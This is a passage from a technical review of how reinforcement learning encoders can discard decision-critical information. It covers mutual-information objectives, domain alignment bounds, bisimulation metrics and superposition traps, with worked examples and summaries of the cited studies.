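- Inverse information, I(A; Z′ | Z), is how much the later representation reveals about the action, given the current one.

Rakelly and colleagues call an objective sufficient if every encoder that maximises it is Q*-sufficient for every reward function. They assume that the training data cover all states and that the encoder reaches the exact maximum. An objective that fails under these ideal conditions has no guarantee in practice either.

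### Why forward information is sufficient

With S and S′ for the true states, the data processing inequality gives

I(Z′; Z, A) ≤ I(S′; Z, A) ≤ I(S′; S, A)

An encoder that copies the whole state reaches the upper limit, so every encoder that maximises forward information reaches it too. Both inequalities then become equalities. The second equality means that the true state S adds no information about S′ once Z and A are known. Two states with the same representation therefore have the same next-state probabilities for every action. Future rewards depend on the present state and action only through the next state, so the two states have equal action values.

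The proof assumes that rewards depend only on the state. Suppose a lamp turns red or green at random at every step, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for pressing the button of the same colour. The lamp's colour does not help to predict the next state, so an encoder can maximise forward information without encoding the colour. An agent that relies on this encoder can only guess which button to press. Rakelly and colleagues acknowledge this exception in a footnote.

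### Leaving out the action

The counterexample for state-only information has four states and two actions. The agent earns a reward when it reaches state 2. The argument does not depend on which action leads where from states 1 and 2, so the table uses the simplest arrangement.

| Current state | Next state after action 0 | Next state after action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
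| 3 | 2 | 1 |

To reach state 2, the agent needs action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 3. But if the training data come from random actions, both states lead to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, so an objective that doesn't include the action can't distinguish them. All four states are equally common in such data, so we can calculate the mutual information for different encoders.

| Encoder | State-only information | Forward information |
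|---|---|---|
| Keeps all four states apart | 2 − 1 = 1 bit | 2 − 0 = 2 bits |
| Merges states 0 and 3 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit |
| Merges states 1 and 2 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 bits |

In each cell, the first number is the entropy of the next representation and the second is the uncertainty left after the prediction. The information is the difference between them. Merging states 0 and 3 lowers both state-only numbers by half a bit, so state-only information stays at its maximum, but forward information falls from 2 bits to 1.

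Rakelly and colleagues ran value iteration, which calculates action values from a model of the environment, on the representation that merges states 0 and 3. The return was 0.5, half the optimal return. They conclude that this representation cannot support the optimal policy, which is true if the policy must be optimal from every starting state.

A better head could still recover almost all of the loss by taking action 1 at the merged representation and action 0 in states 1 and 2. From state 0, the agent would then alternate between states 0 and 2 and earn a reward every second step, which is the best possible rate. From state 3, it would miss one reward and then do the same. Value iteration does not find this policy because, in the merged model, every action in states 1 and 2 leads to the same next state. As in the two-room example, most of the loss is decision regret. If chance, rather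 than the agent's action, decided whether state 0 or state 3 came next, no head could avoid the ambiguity, and the halved return would be recognition regret.

### Features outside the agent's control

Inverse information favours the parts of the state that the agent's actions affect, which seems a natural way to discard irrelevant detail. It can also discard information the agent needs, because the best action can depend on something the agent does not affect. Rakelly and colleagues give the example of a car at a traffic light. The rewards below are 1 for obeying the light and 0 for disobeying it.

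| Current state | After stopping | After going |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | Waiting at red (reward 1) | Past a red light (reward 0) |
| Green light | Waiting at green (reward 0) | Past a green light (reward 1) |

Suppose an encoder merges the two current states but keeps the four outcomes apart. If the car stops or goes with equal probability, the action has an entropy of 1 bit, and the outcome always reveals which action the car took. Inverse information is therefore 1 bit, its maximum, even though the encoder has dropped the colour of the light when the car has to choose. If both colours are equally likely, any head earns 0.5 on average instead of 1. The car cannot choose the colour it meets, so all of this loss is recognition regret.

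Rakelly and colleagues also considered adding I(R; Z), which trains the encoder to predict the immediate reward R of the current state. This does not help, because the car receives no reward in either of the merged states. Predicting the next reward from the representation and the action would separate them, but that objective could also fail if the reward arrived several steps later.

### Catching fruit

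To test whether trained networks lose information in the same way, Rakelly and colleagues used a video game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They collected 50,000 steps of random play, trained one encoder with each objective, and froze the encoders. They then trained a new agent on each encoder's output with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using five random seeds per experiment. In a second version of the game, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit.

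Inverse information does not require the encoder to keep the fruit's position, because the agent does not control the fruit. State-only information does not require it to keep the state of the gripper, because one action can change the gripper, so the present state gives no information about the gripper at the next step. Rakelly and colleagues trained decoders to recover each feature from the representation to find out what the encoders had kept. They also repeated the experiment with ten coloured circles in the background, which changed at random at every step. The table gives the decoding error on a plain background and then with the circles.

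| Game and objective | Paddle | Fruit | Gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game, forward | 0.10, 0.13 | 0.10, 0.14 | – |
| Original game, inverse | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.37, 0.47 | – |
| Gripper game, forward | 0.10, 0.12 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.25 |
| Gripper game, state-only | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.50 |

The large errors occur where the theory predicts. With state-only information, the decoder did about as well as chance on the gripper. Forward information preserved the gripper better, but an error of 0.30 is still high, so training in practice did not fully achieve what the proof guarantees.

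On the plain background, agents with the inverse encoder learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower return, and state-only encoders had a similar effect in the gripper game. Agents with the forward encoder did at least as well as agents that learned directly from images. Adding the circles widened these differences, though agents that learned directly from images also did poorly, and the inverse encoder failed in both games. Rakelly and colleagues suggest that an encoder may represent the circles instead of the fruit if its objective doesn't reward representing the fruit.

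The inverse encoder was at a further disadvantage because its training penalized the amount of information it kept. The researchers made this penalty as strong as they could without worsening the encoder's predictions of the action. Without it, the encoder might have kept information about the fruit by accident. The experiment therefore shows that the inverse objective permits this loss, but not how often ordinary training with that objective causes it.

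Poor exploration does not explain the low returns. Rakelly and colleagues also trained heads to predict nearly optimal action values, taken from an agent that knew the true positions. The policies based on the inverse encoder in the original game, and on the state-only encoder in the gripper game, were still poor, even though the average error in the predicted values was about the same for all the encoders. These policies probably did badly because small errors in a few important states can change the agent's choice.

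All of these encoders were frozen. Neither the proofs nor the experiments cover agents that train on an auxiliary objective and reward together, where the reward can supply information that the objective leaves out.

### The price of keeping everything predictable

Forward information guarantees sufficiency by keeping everything that helps predict the future, whether or not it matters for the task. For a driving agent, this includes objects far from the road. The encoder can ignore background circles that change at random, but not ones that move smoothly. When Rakelly and colleagues made the circles bounce around the screen, the forward encoder still worked well, but they warn that a small network might use up its capacity on a more complex moving background and fail to encode the fruit.

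In the four-state task, states 1 and 2 offer the same choices, so an agent that collects its reward on arrival loses nothing if the encoder merges them. Merging them still lowers forward information from 2 bits to 1.5, so an encoder that maximises forward information keeps a distinction the agent doesn't need. Rakelly and colleagues leave open whether the smallest representation that maximises forward information is also the smallest sufficient one. When rewards are collected on arrival, it is not the smallest sufficient one in this task.

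Some newer systems combine objectives. *SLIP-VLA* (2026) trains a robot policy on both forward and inverse prediction, and *Σ-LeWM* (2026) adds an inverse and a backward objective to a world model that learns by forward prediction. Each addition improved results on a cube task, and using both worked best. In theory, adding inverse information is safe if the training actions are uniformly random. An encoder that copies the state then maximises both objectives, so any encoder that maximises their sum also maximises forward information. Inverse prediction alone is riskier. In *UI-Oceanus* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, pre-training on inverse prediction gave a score of 48.2%, compared with 51.0% without this pre-training and 54.4% with forward prediction. The paper attributes the low score to inverse prediction being an easy task that teaches the model little, so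 the result is not direct evidence of lost information.

Another approach keeps only what matters for control, without using rewards. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) studies empowerment, an objective that trains a set of skills with distinguishable outcomes. Empowerment produces a forward representation, which groups states by what the agent can bring about next, and a backward representation, which groups them by how the agent can reach them.

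Under the assumptions of Bastankhah and colleagues, the forward representation merges two states that offer the same outcomes, even if the agent needs different actions to produce them. They present this merging as an advantage, since a skill such as jumping should carry over when a game swaps its buttons. But states 0 and 3 in the four-state task also differ only by a swap of the two actions. A head that received only the forward representation and had to output actions could not choose the correct action in both states. A head that chose among skills would avoid the problem, because the skills still have access to the full state.

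### The encoder gap

Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, apply similar ideas to robots with unknown physical properties. Each episode has a hidden context C, such as the mass of the robot's body, which stays fixed throughout. The encoder receives a short window O of recent experience and produces a code Z, and the policy acts on the current state and the code. If τ is the experience of the whole episode, the information about the context that the code lacks splits into two parts:

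I(C; τ) − I(C; Z) = [I(C; τ) − I(C; O)] + [I(C; O) − I(C; Z)]

The first bracket is the processing gap, which arises because the window is too short. The second is the encoder gap, which is the information in the window that the encoder drops.

In their single-choice example, two equally likely contexts need opposite actions. The right action earns 1 and the wrong one −1, and the observation indicates the correct context 90% of the time. An encoder that passes on the observation unchanged has an encoder gap of zero, but the best average reward is still only 0.8. The 0.2 shortfall from the maximum reward comes entirely from the observation.

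Gu and colleagues also argue that the total gap is zero exactly when the best policy on the code matches one that knows the context. Their proof assumes that different contexts always have different optimal action values, which need not be true. If the hidden property only changed how a flag on the robot fluttered, an encoder could drop it without hurting performance and still have a positive gap. A positive encoder gap therefore does not establish that the encoder hurt performance, though a zero gap does rule this out.

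Measuring the loss directly avoids this problem. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, did so for a controller that decides whether a language model should help, refuse or ask for clarification. They divided its excess loss into three parts, due to missing information, a restricted set of decision rules and imperfect training. In a pair of requests chosen as an illustration, the controller's two on/off features were identical for a harmless request about an accessible meeting and a request for fabricated documents. Based on human ratings, the average loss was 0.05 if the controller could tell the requests apart and 0.3125 for the best single response to both. Across 96 test cases, the average loss due to missing information was about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

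### Training the encoder and policy separately

Gu and colleagues' training objective has one term for the policy and another for the encoder. The policy term is the expected return plus a bonus for varied actions, calculated with the encoder fixed. The encoder minimises

β I(Z; O) − I(C; Z)

which rewards information about the context and penalises everything else it keeps from the window. The weight β starts near zero and rises during training, so the encoder keeps a lot of detail at first and discards more later. Their algorithm, BCPO, alternates between updating the encoder and updating the policy, and reward never changes the encoder directly. The encoder instead learns by giving similar codes to windows from the same context and different codes to windows from different contexts, so the designer must know which training episodes share a context.

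They tested BCPO and seven other methods on six simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each. They multiplied the relevant masses (and, in CartPole, the pole's length) by factors between 0.75 and 2 during training and between 0.5 and 2.5 during testing. The table compares BCPO's average test return with those of two of the other methods, PEARL and ObsAug. PEARL uses the same encoder design as BCPO but a different objective, while ObsAug has no encoder and gives the policy the whole window.

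| Task | Numbers in the state | BCPO | PEARL | ObsAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 5 | 365 | 296 | 419 |
| Hopper | 11 | 1,234 | 1,104 | 1,477 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 1,652 | 1,559 | 1,742 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 3,129 | 976 | 2,178 |
| Ant | 105 | 1,965 | 1,741 | 102 |
| Humanoid | 348 | 2,106 | 1,876 | 698 |

In Gu and colleagues' figures, BCPO ranks first among the eight methods on three of the six tasks (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid), although they write that it leads on five. Those leads are small compared with the variation between runs. On Humanoid, BCPO beat the runner-up by 25 points, but the standard deviation across its runs was about 170. The comparison with PEARL is more favourable, as BCPO scored higher on all six tasks with the same encoder design.

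ObsAug has an encoder gap of zero by construction, and it beat BCPO on the three tasks at the top of the table. On Ant and Humanoid it did very badly, even in the contexts it had trained on, so it failed to learn rather than to generalise. A ten-step window contains over a thousand numbers on Ant and over three thousand on Humanoid. The policy had all the available information about the context but could not learn to use it.

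## Training encoders to ignore differences: domain invariance and behavioural similarity

Too much input can make an agent fail, as happened on Ant and Humanoid when the policy received ten steps of raw experience. Designers therefore often train encoders to ignore particular differences between observations, such as colours, backgrounds or camera angles. This helps if the best action does not depend on those differences, but otherwise the training removes critical features.

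### Invariance and loss

An encoder is invariant to a feature, or equivalently discards it, if changing that feature never changes the representation. In the coloured-door mazes, an encoder that reads only the door's colour is invariant to the door's position, which is the wrong invariance once the doors are grey.

Data augmentation can produce invariance by altering the training images at random while leaving the rewards unchanged. If a program repaints the key and door of every maze in a random colour, colour no longer predicts where the door is. An agent that memorises one route per colour then fails in training, so the reward favours an encoder that finds the door.

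Now suppose the program repaints traffic lights in the same way, while the simulator still rewards the car according to the original colour. The painted colour carries no information about the right action, so the car can only guess unless there is another cue, such as whether the upper or lower lamp is lit. The test images show the true colours again, but nothing in training encouraged the encoder to distinguish them. Repainting only the buildings would have removed the spurious cue and kept the critical one, but the designer has to know beforehand which cue is which.

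### Braking in two domains

A designer who does not know which features to remove may still have images from two settings, called domains, such as a simulator and real streets. Typically only one, the source domain, has labels (correct answers). Many methods then train the encoder to produce a domain-invariant representation, meaning that each value occurs equally often in both domains. They do this by training a second network to predict the domain from the representation, while training the encoder to make those predictions fail. Designers hope that a head trained on the source domain will then also work in the other, the target domain.

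Suppose braking is right in 90% of images from a city centre and 10% of images from a country road. If the representation has the same distribution in both domains, any head that uses it brakes equally often in both. A head that made no mistakes would brake in 90% of the city images and 10% of the country ones, so every head must make mistakes in at least one domain.

| How often the head brakes | Lowest possible error in the city | Lowest possible error on the country road | Sum |
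|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 90% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| 10% | 80% | 0% | 80% |

The two error rates always sum to at least 0.8, the difference between the two correct braking rates. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proved this for algorithms that must give two groups of people positive decisions at the same rate, and the same mathematics applies here.

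An encoder that reads the light perfectly would allow zero error in both domains. But training penalises it because it outputs "red" far more often in the city, which makes the domains easy to tell apart. If the domains are only partly aligned, so that the probability of any set of representations differs by at most δ between them, the errors still sum to at least 0.8 − δ.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, had proved a related bound:

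sum of errors ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y measures how much the labels differ between the domains, d_Z measures how much the representations differ, and the bound applies when d_Y is at least d_Z. For the braking example with perfect alignment, this bound is only about 0.27, which is much looser than the bound of 0.8.

Alignment can fail even when the braking rates are equal. Zhao and colleagues construct a source domain of numbers between −1 and 0, where the label is 1 above −½, and a target domain of numbers between 1 and 2, where the label is 1 below 1½. A rule that assigns 1 to numbers between −½ and 1½, and 0 to all others, labels both domains correctly. An encoder that adds 1 to the source numbers and subtracts 1 from the target numbers aligns the domains exactly, since both now run from 0 to 1. But the label is now 1 in the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Any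 head therefore labels each encoded number correctly in one domain and wrongly in the other, so its error rates in the two domains sum to 1.

They also trained networks to transfer digit recognition between three image collections with different digit frequencies. Accuracy in the target domain rose quickly, in fewer than 10 iterations, then gradually fell while accuracy in the source domain kept rising. We would expect this from the bound, although the experiment does not rule out other causes of the decline.

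### What a new head could recover

The bound of 0.8 applies to one head that serves both domains. A head retrained for the country road alone could be wrong only 10% of the time by never braking. If each mistake carries a penalty of 1, recognition regret there is at most 0.1, however badly the original head performs. In the example with numbers, a new head could learn the reversed rule and make no mistakes. Alignment can therefore make an agent perform badly in the target domain without making its encoder under-specific there.

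Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, tested this with handwritten digits. They kept all ten digits in the source domain, and the more digits they removed from the target domain, the worse the aligned networks did there. They then froze the encoders and trained new heads with target labels. These heads did almost as well as networks trained entirely on the target domain, so the old heads had caused most of the drop in performance.

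Alignment can also help considerably when the label rates match. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results on digits laid over colour photographs. Networks trained only on plain digits were more than 55% accurate on these images. Adding unlabelled examples of the images to the training data raised accuracy to more than 80%, and training with labelled examples raised it above 95%.

### A loss that unlabelled images cannot reveal

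An encoder can keep the wrong feature even with perfect alignment and a perfect source score. Johansson and colleagues show this with two features, which we can think of as the traffic light and the building from the car example. In the source domain, red lights appear with brick buildings and green lights with white ones, and the target domain swaps the pairs. All colours are equally common in both domains, and the encoder can keep only one of the two features.

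Whichever feature the encoder keeps, the representations of the two domains are perfectly aligned and the head can be right every time in the source domain. But in the target domain, the head is always right if the encoder keeps the light and always wrong if it keeps the building.

A new head could fix this by reversing its rule. But if all four combinations were equally common in the target domain, we still couldn't tell the two encoders apart without target labels. The building encoder would then have a recognition regret of 0.5, when a correct choice earns 1.

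The problem arises because the encoder is not invertible, meaning that we cannot recover the image from its representation. "Brick" stands for images with a red light and images with a green one. The right action for each image never changes, but the right action for "brick" depends on how common the two kinds of image are. Johansson and colleagues bound the target error by three terms:

target error ≤ reweighted source error + lack of support + excess information loss

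A designer can estimate the first two from labelled source images and unlabelled target images. The third measures how much worse the head does because the meaning of each representation has changed between domains. It is zero for an invertible encoder, but calculating it for any other encoder requires target labels.

### Matching support and rebuilding images

Johansson and colleagues replace alignment, which requires each representation to be equally common in both domains, with a "lack of support" term. The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur. The term penalises only representations that are common in the target domain and rarer than some threshold in the source. In the braking example, an encoder that reads the light incurs no penalty if the threshold is 10% or lower, because it outputs "red" and "green" at least 10% of the time each in the city.

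Matching support does not solve the problem with the buildings, because brick and white also occur in both domains. For that problem, Johansson and colleagues suggest a reconstruction penalty. A decoder rebuilds the image from the representation, and training penalises the encoder for the decoder's errors. An encoder that dropped the light would be penalised because the decoder could not rebuild it.

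Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off between Reconstruction Loss and Feature Alignment for Domain Generalization*, study the harder case in which the designer has no images from the target domain. No one can know in advance which details will matter there, but an encoder that preserves nearly everything will also preserve those details. The training loss is the sum of the classification error, an alignment penalty and a reconstruction penalty.

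Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the best achievable alignment never gets worse as the designer tolerates more reconstruction error. This is weaker than their conclusion that no encoder can perfect both alignment and reconstruction, because the theorem also allows the best alignment to stay the same, as it would if the two domains were identical. But when the domains look different, the two goals do conflict, because an encoder that lets the decoder rebuild the background also reveals which domain the image came from.

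Reconstruction also has a weakness when the penalty is the average squared error over pixels, because small objects contribute little to it. A traffic light that covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 × 64 image makes up 0.1% of it, so an encoder could drop the light with almost no increase in the penalty.

### One head that is best in every domain

Another approach ignores how common each representation is and looks at what the head should do with it. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, look for an encoder on which a single head is optimal in all training domains at once:

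maximise the total reward over all domains, subject to the head being the best one for that encoder in each domain

In the braking example, an encoder that encodes the light passes this test. "Brake at red" is the best rule both in the city and on the country road, even though red lights are nine times as common in one as in the other. An encoder that encodes the building fails if brick usually means red in one domain and green in the other, because the best heads would then be opposites. If brick means red in every training domain, the building encoder passes too. The method can therefore reject a spurious cue only if the cue's meaning varies in training, and in the coloured-door mazes the meaning of the colours never varied.

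Their algorithm gives each domain its own head, and the agent acts on the average of the heads. The algorithm updates the heads in turn, each to raise the reward in its own domain. The encoder can even pass on the observation unchanged, an option their paper describes as effective. In that case the encoder loses no information, and any invariance comes from the heads.

Sonar and colleagues tested the method in a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The key was red in one training domain, green in the other and grey in the test. The new method did significantly better with grey keys than standard training. The key's colour was irrelevant rather than spurious, since it did not indicate where anything was, and the difficulty was recognising a key of a new colour. Training on two colours does not guarantee that an encoder can do this. An encoder that detected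 only strongly red or strongly green pixels would support the same optimal head in both training domains but miss a grey key. Sonar and colleagues acknowledge that good performance in new domains may be impossible without assumptions about how those domains relate to the training domains.

### Invariant prediction in block MDPs

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) makes such assumptions explicit. In a block MDP, each observation can come from only one state, so a perfect encoder could always recover the state. The paper considers families of block MDPs that differ only by an observation shift.

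If the observation is a list of variables, it can be proved that the encoder should keep every variable that influences the reward, directly or through later steps. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the immediate reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. But future rewards also depend on the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity, so an encoder that kept only what predicts the immediate reward would lose these two critical features.

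For simple linear problems, a statistical test can pick out these variables by checking which relationships stay the same across environments. Zhang and colleagues tried this with three variables, one of which had no influence on the others. Given data from three training environments, the test discarded that variable, and predictions from the remaining two had no error in new environments. An ordinary linear predictor gave the discarded variable some weight, so its error grew without limit as that variable moved further from its training values.

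For images, they train one encoder for what the environments share and another for what is specific to each. A decoder combines the two to predict the next image, and a further network predicts the reward from the shared part. They tested this in three settings, each with ten random seeds:

- With a simulated running robot and two background colours in training, the method predicted the robot's movement against two new colours better than a model trained on the pooled data.
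- When the camera angle changed instead, errors in imitating an expert grew in the new view, but more slowly than with the other methods.
- In a pole-balancing task, the agent received the true state with some noise, plus a noise-free copy multiplied by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 in the test. The drop in reward from training to test was much smaller than with standard training.

The pole-balancing test is the hardest because the misleading copy was a cleaner signal in training than the real state. The copy had a different meaning for each of the numbers 1 and 2, and invariant methods need this variation.

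The image version also penalizes the shared encoder when its output reveals which environment an image came from. This is the same kind of alignment as in the braking example. If the agent visits different states in different environments, the penalty discourages the encoder from distinguishing those states, and only the prediction terms counteract this.

### Behavioural similarity

Domains are not the only source of information about what to ignore. Bisimulation metrics use rewards instead, placing two states close together if they lead to similar rewards now and later. The version that most deep learning methods use depends on the agent's current policy π:

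d(s, u) = |r(s) − r(u)| + γ × (distance between the next states of s and u)

Here r(s) is the average reward that π earns in state s. If the next state is random, the second term is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing the possible next states of s with those of u. The encoder learns to make the distance between two representations equal to d.

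If nothing is random, the formula gives the discounted sum of the absolute differences between two states' rewards at each step. For example, if an agent walks down a corridor to a goal with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the distance between states three and five steps from the goal is 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ = 1.32. Their values differ by only 0.9³ − 0.9⁵ = 0.14. The distance is always at least as large as the difference in value, so two states at distance zero must have the same value under π.

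Two situations at distance zero under the metric can have different best actions. Suppose a car earns 1 for the right choice at a traffic light, and the episode then ends. If it brakes at red lights with probability p and goes at green lights with probability q, the distance between the two situations is |p − q|. For a car that drives perfectly, this is |1 − 1| = 0, so an encoder that fitted the metric exactly would merge red and green. In practice, the encoder usually learns from reward as well, which discourages it from merging them.

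The original bisimulation metric does not have this flaw. It compares the two states action by action and uses the largest difference, so braking at red and braking at green count as different. States at distance zero have the same optimal value for every action, which satisfies the stricter form of sufficiency that Rakelly and colleagues require. The metric also lets the encoder drop a moving background that does not affect rewards, which the forward-information objective would keep. But the largest difference is impractical to compute when there are infinitely many actions, as in most robot tasks.

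Neither metric determines which feature should separate two states. In the coloured-door mazes, an encoder that used only the door's colour could reproduce all the training distances.

### When every reward is zero

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, identified a more immediate danger. Suppose the agent in the corridor has not yet learned to reach the goal, so its policy earns zero reward everywhere. Then |r(s) − r(u)| is zero for every pair of states, and setting all the distances to zero satisfies the formula. More generally, they prove that

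largest distance ≤ largest reward difference / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the distance between two states is at most ten times the largest difference in reward, so if rewards do not differ, every distance is zero. The metric then trains the encoder to give every state the same representation, even though the states differ in ways that matter for reaching the goal. This collapse can persist, because an agent that cannot tell states apart is unlikely to find the reward that would separate them. The original metric avoids the collapse in theory because it includes actions that the policy never takes, but an agent that has never received a reward has no data from which to estimate that metric.

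The opposite failure can also occur. Existing methods estimate the next states with a learned model, and if its predictions keep spreading the representations apart, the distances can grow without limit. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong propose three remedies:

- They cap the length of the representations at the theoretical maximum, which stops the growth.
- They add a reward for reaching states that the model predicts badly, so that rewards are no longer all equal and the agent explores.
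- They train the encoder to reveal which action led from one state to the next, which a collapsed encoder could not do.

They tested these remedies on a version of CartPole that gave a reward only within 1% of the usual range of angles. An earlier method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), did badly, while Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the standard algorithm, solved the task without any metric, so the metric was an obstacle here. When they added many irrelevant random numbers to the observations, SAC failed as well, but the metric with the remedies succeeded. In a task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, no method made progress without the exploration reward, and DBC also needed its representations capped.

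The remedies do not guarantee that the encoder keeps what the agent needs. For example, an encoder trained to predict the action (an inverse-information objective) can discard the colour of a traffic light. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong themselves warn that removing information that seems unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in new situations.

Later methods address the collapse in other ways. In *SimSR*, Zang, Li and Wang (2022) scale all representations to length 1 and measure the angle between them. They argue that this prevents states with different values from collapsing together. But if every reward is zero, all states have the same value, and the formula still allows an encoder to map them all to one point. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the reward difference with a difference between predicted rewards. It proves that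 distances stay above zero on average, even where the true reward is always zero, as long as the predictions contain some random error. This rules out a complete collapse, but random error could also separate two states that differ only in their background.

### A test of 370 configurations

Researchers had mostly judged these methods by reward and had usually combined the metric with other training objectives, so it was unclear how much the metric contributed. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five metric-based methods with two simpler ones, SAC and DeepMDP, in 370 combinations of task and distraction. DeepMDP adds two objectives to SAC, predicting the reward and predicting the next representation. The distractions included random numbers added to the state, and photographs, videos or random pixels shown behind a simulated robot.

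They also measured how well each encoder ignored the distractions. Let Pos be the average distance between representations of the same state with different distractions, and Neg the average distance between representations of randomly chosen observations. The denoising factor is

(Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

If Pos is 1 and Neg is 3, the factor is 0.5. It reaches its maximum of 1 when distractions have no effect on the representation, so it measures invariance but not sufficiency. In the fruit-catching game, an encoder that kept the paddle's position and dropped everything else would score 1, even though the agent would have no information about the fruit.

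SimSR did best on most tasks where the agent received the state as numbers, and RAP did best on most image tasks. But SAC and DeepMDP were also strong, and DBC, the metric method researchers most often use for comparison, was consistently the worst. Luo and colleagues then added layer normalization, a standard step that rescales a network's outputs, to the encoders for six of the number-based tasks. The table averages their rewards for each task over those six tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000.

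| Method | Uses a bisimulation-type metric | Without layer normalization | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with capped representations | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | 776 | 772 |

Normalizing representations more than doubled DeepMDP's reward and brought it level with SimSR, which already normalized its own. SimSR also predicts the next representation, and its reward fell sharply when Luo and colleagues stopped using this prediction to train the encoder. Much of SimSR's advantage therefore came from normalization and next-representation prediction, neither of which requires a metric.

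To isolate the metric's effect, Luo and colleagues collected data with a SAC agent and trained separate encoders on the metric alone. These encoders ignored distractions to some extent, but less well than encoders trained only to predict the next representation. Adding the metric to that prediction objective generally did not improve the denoising factor further. Luo and colleagues conclude that the metric by itself is of marginal benefit.

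The choice of distractions may have made earlier results look better than they were. Most studies had used greyscale videos as backgrounds, but these were hardly more difficult than a plain background, even for SAC. New colour videos caused a much larger drop in reward between training and test, and random pixels were the hardest background.

The benchmark covers only simulated movement tasks with SAC as the underlying algorithm. Its distractions change independently of the task, so it tests irrelevant features but not spurious ones.

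## Encoders fitted to the agent's own habits

Luo and colleagues' distractions did not depend on the agent's actions, but those actions can also create spurious features, because they determine which states the agent visits. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrated this in a maze where the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour. The agent can remember the signal, but once it has learned a different route for each colour, its location also reveals the colour. In a test version, ice in the middle of the maze pushed the agent from one route onto the other, and its return fell. The time-stamp encoder in the three-state task had the same weakness, because the time step revealed the state only while the agent followed its usual path.

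In that maze, the agent's habit showed only because of the ice. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that needs no outside change. The agent's encoder is the best possible for the data the agent collects. With this encoder, an alternative action earns less than the usual one, so the agent avoids it and never collects the data that would improve the encoder. If the agent switched to the alternative action and refitted the encoder, it would earn more.

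### Superposition

The failure depends on superposition, in which a network stores more features than its representation has dimensions. The encoder gives each feature a direction in the representation, multiplies that direction by the feature's value, and adds up the results. The head reads a feature by measuring how far the sum extends along that feature's direction. The readings are exact if the directions are at right angles, but if two directions overlap, part of one feature's value leaks into the reading of the other, an error called interference.

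Only two directions can be at right angles in two dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

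Overlap is harmless if the features never occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found that correlations between features, and not only their rarity, affect how a network arranges them. In reinforcement learning, the agent's choices can change these correlations.

### Three features in two dimensions

In Shi and colleagues' main example, the agent chooses branch S or branch E and then observes two of three features. On S, it observes either features 1 and 3 or features 2 and 3, with equal probability. On E, it observes either features 1 and 3 or features 1 and 2. The feature values are random, with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent has to report both observed values, and its reward is a base reward for the branch minus the squared errors.

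The encoder gives each feature a direction in two dimensions. The readout, the part of the head that reports the values, is tied to the encoder, meaning that it uses the same directions. Write g₁₂ for the squared cosine of the angle between the directions of features 1 and 2, which is 0 at right angles and 1 on a shared line. Without noise, reading a pair with squared cosine g produces an expected error of 2g. Each pair occurs half the time on its branch, so the average errors are g₁₃ + g₂₃ on S and g₁₂ + g₁₃ on E. If the agent chooses E with probability p, the encoder minimises

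(1 − p)(g₁₃ + g₂₃) + p(g₁₂ + g₁₃) = p g₁₂ + g₁₃ + (1 − p) g₂₃

When the agent never chooses E, p is 0 and g₁₂ disappears from the loss. The remaining terms are zero only if features 1 and 2 are both at right angles to feature 3, which in two dimensions puts them on the same line. This does no harm on S, where the two features never occur together.

On E, they occur together half the time. The readout then reports the sum of the two values for each (or their difference, if the directions are opposite), with an expected squared error of 2. The average error on E is therefore 1. With base rewards of 0 for S and 0.5 for E, the returns are:

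| Encoder fitted to | Features on the same line | Return from S | Return from E |
|---|---|---|---|
| S only | 1 and 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| E only | 2 and 3 | −1 | 0.5 |

An agent that always chooses S earns 0 and would lose 0.5 by trying E. If it chose E and refitted its encoder, it would earn 0.5 with the same two dimensions.

### The loss as recognition regret

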